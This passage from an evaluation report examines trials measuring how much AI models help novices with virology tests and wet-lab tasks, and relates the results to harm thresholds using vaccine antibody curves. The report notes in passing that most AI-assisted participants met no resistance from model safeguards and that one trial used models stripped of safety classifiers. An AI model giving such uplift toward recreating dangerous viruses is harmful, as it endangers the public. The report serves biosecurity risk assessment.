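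| Laboratory knowledge of dangerous pathogens | 31% | 61% | 60% |
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced biology research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Beam's VCT score would have reached the trigger under Anthropic's 2025 rule, but it hardly matters under Reflection's rule because other open-weight models do about as well. All 13 models that Reflection compared scored above the expert reference on the test about dangerous pathogens.

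Reflection also ran its own trial, in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten worked with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, and no one knew which model they had. A specialist graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but the median was zero in both because eight of the ten people with Kimi and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. The comparison therefore depends on three people. One person with Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, and another scored about 10. If chance had put the high scorer in the Beam group in exchange for someone who scored zero, and the high scorer had done equally well there, Beam would have averaged 6.0 and Kimi 1.0.

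Reflection AI reports a slight safety advantage for Beam but acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant. It concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial gives this some support, because 17 of the 20 participants scored zero and so can't have gained any points from a model. The trial can't measure uplift for the other three, because no group worked without AI. The person who scored 56 may have gained nearly all of those points from Kimi, or may have been unusually good at this kind of task.

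A single participant can matter more than the median suggests, because misuse risk comes from the few people who succeed. A model that did nothing for nine attackers but brought the tenth close to success would be alarming, and ten people are too few to detect such a pattern reliably. Even if none of the ten succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Reflection points out that plans on paper are only a step towards success, and it has started trials in real laboratories for more capable models.

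One strong argument for a relative threshold is that withholding Beam would prevent little harm if attackers can already download an equally helpful model, Kimi K3. But the baseline rises as better models are released. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success alone and a 15% chance with the best existing model. A new model that raises the chance to 16% adds only one point, which may seem tolerable. After ten such releases, the chance is 25%, although no company ever added more than a point. Anthropic's 2025 tests instead measured success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. Measuring against a fixed reference would capture the whole rise, but it would also count help that attackers could already get elsewhere against each new model.

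## A trial of novices on computer-based biology tasks

Reflection AI's trial had no group working without AI, and Anthropic's planning trial had at most ten people in each group. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a larger comparison of novices with and without AI. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, ran the trial with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. The VCT's novice score of 5.1% comes from this trial. It measured participants' scores on hazard tests, so it shows how close people using a model come to the model's own score.

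### Who took part

The 57 participants were in two cohorts with different designs. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered six sets of questions. These included the VCT, a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens; a test of general molecular biology; LAB-Bench, a set of biology research problems; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The ten participants had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question, and only two of them worked on each one.

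The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They did longer tasks, with 15 people on each. Three were programming tasks of up to five hours, and one was a virology planning task of up to 13 hours.

The control group could use the internet but not AI. The other participants could also choose among several leading AI models from mid-2025, and they sent a third of their messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

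The novice category was fairly loose. According to Scale Labs, the company's research arm, some participants had experience evaluating and prompting language models, so they may have been better than most beginners at using one. One control participant mentioned past laboratory work in their notes.

### What the novices scored

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), so it is larger than the ratio of the accuracies themselves. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%. Starting from 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of 12% to 27%.

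The gain was larger on the VCT. The table adds Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from SecureBio's earlier run on the whole test, but the novices answered only 60 of the test's questions. The last column repeats the six-statement calculation.

| Who answered | VCT score | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, internet only | 5.1% | 61% |
| Expert virologists | 22.2% | 78% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 81% |
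| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 37.6% | 85% |

The gain does not depend on the VCT's strict scoring. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements each answer would need to add or drop to be correct, and the novices with AI were closer to the right answer at every 30-minute check.

The novices with AI beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests that had one, including the VCT and the test about dangerous pathogens (41.3% against 31.0%). They scored below the baseline on general molecular biology (25.3% against 32.5%).

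The comparison with experts is less secure than the comparison with controls. With two people answering each of 60 questions, each group gave about 120 VCT answers. Even if every answer were independent, the margin of error on 27.7% would be about 8 points, and the expert average is only 5.5 points lower. The time limits also favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30. With 90 minutes, the experts would probably have scored higher. The 22.6-point gain over the controls is much too large for chance variation in the answers to explain, though it rests on ten people.

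Uplift varied widely between the longer tasks. On one programming task, participants with AI averaged 77.8% and controls 16.7%, while on another both groups scored zero. On the 13-hour virology task, controls scored slightly higher (58.2% against 53.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because everyone received the key scientific paper and so had to interpret a source rather than find one. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

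### How much of the score reaches the user

Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Laboratory knowledge of dangerous pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

One way to express the loss is as the share of the possible gain that the user obtained:

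share = (novice with AI − novice alone) / (model alone − novice alone)

On the VCT, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, the share is 22.6 / 32.5, or about 70%. On the test about dangerous pathogens, it is about 100% of the average model's advantage. The figures are rough, partly because participants could switch between models. They are still direct evidence that beginners using a model gain at least part of its advantage on a written test, which a ranking of models and experts could not show.

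Humanity's Last Exam is the exception, because the novices with AI beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps most on less structured questions. That may be true, but the novices had only 18 questions, with one participant on each, so their score of 27.8% is five correct answers. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this test early because some participants had found some of its questions posted in full online.

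Novices may have lost marks by trusting the models too little. Most tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed doubt when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more tended to score higher. The best strategy on many of these tests was therefore to copy the model's answer, and a novice who did so would get the same score as the model.

Research outside biology suggests that the loss can be much greater. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Three models from 2024, working alone, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than a control group relying on whatever they would normally use at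 home.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had described the problem incompletely. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important details. Many people also left the right condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded with the matching scenario.

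The loss can also differ between models, which matters for any cut score. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions to answer with either a strong model or a weaker one. The strong model alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than the weaker one, but its users were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than the weaker model's users, depending on whether they had first tried the question themselves. People left out parts of the question, which lowered the strong model's accuracy more, and they sometimes caught the weaker model's mistakes.

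The two models kept their order, but the gap between them shrank by more than half. A company that took a 25-point gap in two models' scores to mean a 25-point gap in the help they give would badly overestimate the difference. Across questions, the model's accuracy alone correlated at only about 0.26 with how much its users improved. Chang and colleagues tested only two models, so this correlation does not show how well scores predict uplift across models, which is what a cut score depends on.

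### Uplift on a test and uplift on a task

The score-to-uplift curve needs a stated task, and in most of this trial the task was the test itself. The 22.6 points are therefore uplift at answering VCT questions. Estimating uplift at a dangerous task would also require knowing how a person's chance of succeeding at that task changes when their assisted score rises from 5% to 28%.

The trial did not measure that, so all three invented curves fit the result. The trial adds novices with AI to the ranking of novices, experts and models, but the harm threshold is as hard to place as before.

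A score above the expert average is especially easy to misread. A film graduate who scores 27.7% by consulting Gemini has beaten the virologists' average of 22.2% but has none of their laboratory experience, so the higher score doesn't make the graduate a better virologist.

The test format probably makes a model look more useful to beginners than it would be in practice. A participant can paste a whole VCT question into a chat window, including a list of statements that contains the right ones. About 80% of the participants with AI asked for direct answers to key questions. In the medical trial, people had to describe the problem in their own words, and much of the loss happened at that step. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a report on a trial of novices in a physical laboratory, warns that people often treat tests like the VCT as predictors of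 usefulness to novices, although experts wrote the questions in technical language.

Tests and laboratory work also differ in feedback. Participants with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, a wrong answer can waste weeks rather than lose a mark, and a beginner may not be able to trace the failure back to the AI's advice.

Other features of the test could make it understate how much the models help. Someone working on a real project can keep asking questions for months and learn along the way. Newer models may also depend less on the user's skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that mid-2025 models did much worse than 2026 models on poorly written requests. The 70% share on the VCT may therefore already be out of date.

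Tests of work done entirely on a computer are much closer to the work itself. A participant who completes a realistic programming task with AI has done that piece of work, so the jump from 16.7% to 77.8% is good evidence of uplift at that step. But this result covers only one step, and the same models gave no measurable help on another.

### The trial's limits and its authors' reading

Participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, and the researchers later asked the controls which obstacles a model might have helped them overcome. People who know they lack the better tool may give up sooner, which would exaggerate the uplift from AI. Zhang and colleagues paid by the hour and did not reward correct answers, partly to discourage cheating, but this also meant that participants lacked an attacker's motivation to persist.

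Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and the researchers added it to imitate real conditions. Only 11% of participants used it, and they found no significant effect on the results. A few participants also found some LAB-Bench questions online, and the researchers asked them not to look at the answers. These problems probably don't explain the rise from 5% to 28% on the VCT, whose questions SecureBio had screened against web searches, but they make the smaller differences hard to trust.

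Zhang and colleagues write that models may be "materially lowering" a historical barrier to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge. The results support this claim for expertise that people can write down, but they provide much weaker evidence about tacit knowledge because every task was digital. The researchers accept that how the results carry over to a physical laboratory is an urgent open question, and Scale Labs says that model capability alone does not determine risk.

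They also worry about safeguards, since 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. They want governments and developers either to show that released models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to strengthen the safeguards substantially. Like Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, this puts the burden of proof on the developer and doesn't require anyone to know where the harm threshold is.

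The harder the physical work is, the more reassuring the gap between test and task should be. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their own and their SecureBio colleagues' laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. An attacker might also avoid the physical work altogether. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares this trial with the physical one, considers a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Uplift on computer-based tasks would matter much more for that person, but neither trial tested this scenario.

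## A laboratory trial of novices with and without AI

Zhang and colleagues tested novices who worked entirely on computers. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which novices also did the physical work. Its report, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describes the largest and longest trial so far of AI assistance for novices in a real laboratory.

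### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

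Participants worked on five tasks: measuring out tiny amounts of liquid (pipetting), keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers called cell culture, cloning and virus production the core sequence, because together they resemble the main laboratory steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Each task used separate, low-risk materials, so nobody carried a single project through all the steps.

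For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines, and let its members read online forums but not post questions. The other group used models without safety classifiers, the filters that stop a model from answering dangerous questions. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in.

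Participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Two couriers who played no part in the judging collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together. The main outcome, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed the whole core sequence.

These novices had more background in science than the film and English graduates in the earlier trial. About 81% were undergraduates, half studied a biological subject, and a third studied another science or technical subject.

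### What the two groups achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
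| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| Whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

The AI group did better on every task except cloning, and its lead in cell culture was close to statistically significant. Its members succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI and 62.5% of those without it succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference (P = 0.025).

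The cell culture result gives some support to the view that models help, but it is not secure. The researchers tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. Even if AI had no effect on any task, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one having a P value of 0.059 or lower. Restricting the comparison to people who kept coming also weakens the benefit of random assignment, since having AI may have influenced who stayed.

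Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers later fitted a statistical model that pooled results from all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62. For the core sequence, the model estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was only 0.79, because the estimate also drew on the tasks where the AI group did better. Pooling is reasonable if AI helps similarly across tasks, but the cloning results suggest that it may not.

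The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, such as starting a task or requesting the right materials. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. These intermediate results are better evidence of some benefit than the final results, but 21 out of 22 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Anyone who reaches a late step also counts at all the earlier ones, so a few persistent people can put their group ahead at many steps.

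The same few people tended to succeed across tasks. In the internet group, five of the nine people who produced the virus also succeeded at cloning, compared with 18% of the whole group. People who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture, but people who used the models more were not clearly more successful. The average over 77 novices may therefore be a poor guide to how unusually able attackers would perform, and they are the ones to worry about.

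### Models above the expert average

At the start, participants could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series. Active Site chose these companies' models because they did well on biology tests, including the VCT and a test of planning how to clone DNA. The researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the last weeks of the trial.

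Each company supplied at least one model that had scored above the expert average of 22.1% on the VCT. OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, and Anthropic had found both Claude models above the average. Some of the older OpenAI models were weaker, and GPT-4o had only roughly matched the median expert. But Gemini and Claude models produced more than half of the text that participants received, so weak models can't fully explain the result.

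Matching experts on the VCT therefore did not by itself mean a large gain for these users on these tasks. The invented early curve, on which uplift begins at a score of 10%, would give about 11 points of uplift for a model scoring 37.6% and 13.5 points for one scoring 43.8%. The trial's 95% interval for the difference in completing the core sequence runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. That result fits the late and flat curves but not a curve as steep as the early one.

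How strongly the trial supports a claim about a harm threshold depends on how much uplift a company would accept. If a company would accept 7 points of uplift for novices on this sequence, the trial would be good evidence that the threshold lay above these models' scores. The trial can't establish which side of the threshold the models were on if the company would accept only 1 point. Because participants switched freely between models, the trial also gives only one rough estimate of how uplift relates to score, which isn't enough to show the shape of the curve.

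The trial also gives that point only for beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from AI at cell culture, but 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of experience, so there were too few experienced people to test the idea properly.

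### Gains the trial could have missed

A trial's power is the chance that it will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Suppose that AI truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people with success rates p₁ and p₂, the uncertainty in the difference between them is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ) ≈ 0.048

The researchers used a one-sided test at the 5% level, for which the cut-off is 1.645. The power is then approximately

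Φ( (p₂ − p₁)/SE − 1.645 ) = Φ( 0.066/0.048 − 1.645 ) ≈ 39%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This approximation is poor when successes are rare, so the researchers used Fisher's exact test, which is stricter. With that test, the power is only about 29%. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach significance, and it had four.

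If AI had really doubled the completion rate, the most likely result would still have been "no significant difference". By the normal approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had. The researchers calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and 75 people per group would have been enough at those rates, but the work turned out to be much harder than their pilot tests had suggested.

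Low power is a reason not to conclude that AI doesn't help, but it isn't evidence that AI did help. Power describes a trial before it starts, and once the results are in, the interval around the effect is a better guide. That interval is centred slightly below zero. If the true success rates had been exactly 6.6% for the internet group and 13.2% for the AI group, four or fewer successes with AI would have happened only about 2% of the time. The interval for the ratio of the two rates still reaches 2.62, mostly because five successes don't establish the internet group's true rate precisely either.

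Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account for general readers, explains that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. Active Site is somewhat confident that AI did not have a large effect, which seems right if "large" means the jump of more than 20 points it had planned for.

### Where the AI group went wrong

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the cloning task to find out whether people had failed because they were clumsy in the laboratory or because the models had given them bad advice.

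Before starting laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. People can do this entirely on a computer, so models ought to be good at it. According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 of them then succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

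But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

| Outcome for the 77 people with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces or the wrong method | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

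Only 29 people therefore reached the hands-on step with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original coding had implied a success rate of 21%. More people failed because of a bad plan than because of a mistake in carrying out a good one.

The 41% is probably too high as an estimate for everyone, because the people who planned correctly may also have had better manual skills. Suppose a better model had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan. If 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group's success rate at cloning would have been about 32% instead of 16%. If the 31 people whose actual plans were bad had succeeded half as often as the others, it would have been about 24%. The internet group's actual rate was 18%.

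Better cloning advice could also have changed the main result. Only 14 of the 77 people with AI succeeded at virus production, so at most 18% could have finished the core sequence, even with perfect cloning. That rate would have been nearly three times the internet group's, a statistically significant difference, but it was unlikely because all 14 would have had to succeed at cloning too.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes 2025 models made, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. This is plausible, but their evidence is how newer models respond to old requests, and nobody has yet observed new participants acting on the answers. Their breakdown of mistakes also covers only the AI group, while uplift depends on how often people without AI made the same mistakes. The original report found that the two groups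 requested correct materials at similar rates.

The planning errors are a problem for anyone who relies on test scores. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their results on a test of this kind of planning, on which several had matched or beaten experts, yet 31 participants ended up with a plan that could not work. The test supplied well-posed questions, whereas participants wrote their own, and the 2025 models performed badly on poorly written ones.

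### The dispute over hands-on skill

Both sides of the debate over what stops novices can cite results from the trial. If the cause is a lack of tacit knowledge, which people usually gain through practice, written advice will add little however well a model scores, as on the flat curve. Uplift may still appear once models improve, as on the late curve, if the cause is bad advice.

Seventeen participants had a workable plan for cloning and still failed, which suggests that hands-on skill mattered. More than four-fifths of the AI group also failed to produce virus. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the trial's paper suggests that people learn sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, more easily from watching than from reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them,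 while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Jia and colleagues, also at SecureBio, object that "tacit knowledge" groups together skills that vary greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole protocol reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years.

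Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement of this last kind is a real barrier, but they don't think an attacker taking the simplest route needs it. They add that many people already have the basic skills. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer organisms, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

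The cell culture result supports them. Cell culture depends on careful handling and a practised eye, and biologists have traditionally taught it in person, yet 55% of the novices with only the internet taught themselves to do it within eight weeks. The paper describes this as much higher than anticipated, although its sample size calculation had assumed 53%.

The reanalysis suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was a substantial cause of the low completion rate, but probably not the only one. If it were the only obstacle, AI should have helped least where the work was most physical. Instead, the largest gain was in cell culture, and there was none in cloning, where planning matters most. But if a lack of hands-on skill were a trivial obstacle, more than 12 of the 29 people with a good plan should have succeeded.

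If basic laboratory skills are easy to learn from videos and textbooks, as Jia and colleagues argue, more people can already do the work without AI. That is a reason to worry about biological attacks in general, but it raises both terms in the uplift formula. The difference between them increases only if a model supplies something else these people lack, such as a correct plan.

The VCT belongs towards the expert end of this range, among the skills that take years to learn, because its questions are mostly about failed experiments that a web search can't explain. If Jia and colleagues are right about the simplest route, an attacker taking it mostly needs the skills at the other end, which the test was not meant to measure. A high VCT score could then matter a great deal for a trained team attempting something unusual but rather little for a beginner.

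Conditions in the laboratory could have biased the trial in either direction. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified the cloning, and didn't ask anyone to set up a laboratory or combine the steps, all of which made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. But participants had only 156 hours, while a determined attacker could spend a year. They also couldn't ask anyone for help and had to leave the work behind when a session ended.

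Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argued in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that such trials may understate what a model can do, because they also measure how well people use it. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though a picture of a failing experiment can help a model troubleshoot it. The concern is fair, but participants who uploaded more images or used the models more did not clearly do better at cell culture. Righetti still thinks the result points to a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from test scores.

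### How forecasters read the result

Even a precise estimate of uplift would not be a harm threshold until somebody connected it to the risk of an attack. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to make that connection, both before and after the results came out.

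| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual completion of the core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected both groups to do better and AI to help more. The virologists knew the work best, yet their median forecast for the internet group was more than four times the actual rate. They may have forgotten how hard the skills were to learn, as experts often do. But there were few virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. Companies often ask specialists how much a model would help a novice, and these forecasts are a reason to check the specialists' answers against trials.

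Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, it fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a new trial in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it finished the core sequence, their median rose to 0.7%.

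A fivefold gain in the laboratory corresponded to roughly a doubling of the estimated risk. One likely reason is that the definition included accidental laboratory leaks, which have little to do with novices using AI.

Estimates like these make it possible to compare a trial result with a stated tolerance for risk. If risk rises linearly with uplift, the 20 points of uplift in the imagined trial add 0.4 percentage points of risk, so the 6.9 points that the real trial couldn't exclude would add about 0.14. That is nearly half of the forecasters' original estimate of the total risk, and a company might well find it unacceptable. The forecasts are opinions and the linear relation is an assumption, but the calculation shows how an effect too small for a trial of this size to detect could be large enough to cross a harm threshold.

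### Laboratory trials since then

No comparable trial with newer models appears to have come out by early December 2026. The other controlled laboratory trials listed by Gupta and colleagues are much smaller. Anthropic's trial had eight people and found no evidence of uplift. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had five people in each group, and its results tended to favour the group with AI, but it was too small to be conclusive.

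Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports more alarming findings from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, and that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. The first finding is about writing a plan, which fits the idea that models help most with planning, though the cloning task did not support that idea in 2025. The second doesn't include a success rate for novices without a model, and in Active Site's trial more than half of the novices without one succeeded at cell culture.

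Reflection AI's laboratory trials are still at an early stage. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test in which AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. The test is closer than the VCT to what Active Site's participants needed help with, but it measures the agents' performance rather than that of the people they might help.

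Righetti attributes the shortage of trials to a lack of skilled staff rather than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for developing the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. However, it also took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four leading models while the trial was running.

After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core sequence if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions without the reanalysis, which gives a reason to expect a higher rate. If 2026 models had turned a third of the AI group's bad cloning plans into successes, ten more people would have finished that task, and the completion rate would have exceeded 7% if just two of them had also succeeded with the virus.

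## Protective antibody levels: how vaccine research located a threshold

Active Site's trial gave one rough point on the score-to-uplift curve for beginners. Vaccine researchers have drawn a similar curve in full, relating antibody levels in people's blood to their chance of falling ill. They call a measurement that predicts protection a correlate of protection. Krammer, Weir and colleagues (2019), in *Immunological assays and correlates of protection for next‐generation influenza vaccines*, use "absolute correlate" for a particular level that protects.

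Antibody levels easily pass the known-groups check. *Immune correlates analysis of the mRNA-1273 COVID-19 vaccine efficacy clinical trial* (Gilbert, Montefiori and colleagues, 2021) reports that four weeks after the second dose of Moderna's vaccine, about 99% of vaccinated people had detectable neutralising antibodies, which stop a virus from infecting cells. Their levels barely overlapped with those of the placebo group. But all 36 vaccinated people who later caught COVID-19 in the period studied also had detectable antibodies. A cut score at the limit of detection would have separated the vaccinated from the unvaccinated almost perfectly, but it would also have classed all 36 as protected.

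### How 1:40 became the line

Influenza researchers usually measure antibodies with the haemagglutination inhibition test. A laboratory dilutes a blood sample in steps and records the titre, the greatest dilution at which the antibodies still stop the virus from clumping red blood cells. A sample with a titre of 1:40 still prevents clumping after a 40-fold dilution, and one with a titre of 1:80 contains about twice as much antibody.

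The usual source for a protective titre is *The role of serum haemagglutination-inhibiting antibody in protection against challenge infection* (Hobson, Curry and colleagues, 1972). The researchers measured the titres of 1,032 adult volunteers, then gave them live, weakened influenza virus through the nose. This let them control the dose and timing, which is impossible in an epidemic. About 380 volunteers became infected. Infection was less likely at higher titres, and 50% protection came somewhere between 1:18 and 1:36.

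Oddly, volunteers with no detectable antibody often seemed less susceptible than those with a little. Comparing the average titres of two groups would have hidden this.

Regulators in the United States and Europe settled on a titre of 1:40. *Evaluation of Antihemagglutinin and Antineuraminidase Antibodies as Correlates of Protection* traces the figure to Hobson's experiment and to a similar study in which 29% of people with titres of about 1:40 to 1:60 became infected. Laboratories commonly double the dilution at each step (1:10, 1:20, 1:40), so 1:40 is the first step above Hobson's range, which may be why it became the convention.

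European regulators then included this threshold in their licensing rules. According to *Safety, Immunogenicity, Efficacy and Effectiveness of Inactivated Influenza Vaccines*, one of their three criteria for adult vaccines was that more than 70% of vaccinated people should reach an antibody titer of 1:40. A pandemic vaccine had to meet all three criteria, while a seasonal vaccine had to meet only one.

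### From a line to a curve

A single threshold treats people with antibody titres of 1:40 and 1:320 as equally protected, and people at 1:20 and 1:10 as equally unprotected. In *Relationship between haemagglutination-inhibiting antibody titres and clinical protection against influenza*, Coudeville, Bailleux and colleagues (2010) replaced the threshold with a continuous curve relating titre to protection. They pooled 15 studies covering about 5,900 adults, of whom 1,304 caught influenza. Researchers deliberately exposed volunteers to the virus in six of the studies and followed people through an influenza season in the other nine.

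Their model separates a person's exposure from the protection that antibodies give:

risk of influenza = λ × (1 − π(T))

π(T) = T^β / (T^β + T₅₀^β)

Here λ is the risk without any protection from these antibodies, T is the titre (40 for 1:40), and π(T) is the share of the risk that the antibodies remove. T₅₀ is the titre that removes half the risk, and β sets how steeply protection rises. The pooled estimates were about 17 for T₅₀ and 1.3 for β, which give these levels of protection:

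| Titre | Protection |
|---|---|
| 1:10 | 33% |
| 1:20 | 55% |
| 1:40 | 75% |
| 1:80 | 88% |
| 1:160 | 95% |
| 1:320 | 98% |

Protection rises gradually with antibody level, without the sudden jumps that would have made Block's pass marks for schools obvious. On this curve, the conventional threshold of 1:40 corresponds to about 75% protection instead of 50%. A threshold chosen for 50% protection would be 1:17, for 80% about 1:50, and for 90% just over 1:90.

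Judging vaccines by a threshold instead of a protection curve can change which one looks better. If one vaccine brings everybody to exactly 1:40, while another brings 65% of people to 1:160 and leaves the rest at 1:20, the first passes the European 70% criterion and the second fails it. But the second gives more protection on average, 81% compared with 75%.

Data from 1,032 volunteers were not enough to locate the 50% point precisely. When Coudeville and colleagues fitted their model to Hobson's data alone, they estimated it at 1:29, with a 95% interval from 1:5 to 1:195. Pooling all 15 studies narrowed the interval to between 1:10 and 1:29. Results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain, and the middle half of the studies had 50% points between roughly 1:10 and 1:30.

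The pooled analysis also found no significant difference between the curves for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, so a given titre predicts the same protection whether it came from a vaccine or an earlier infection. The equivalent for a hazard test would be that two models with the same score gave the same uplift, but confounding makes this doubtful.

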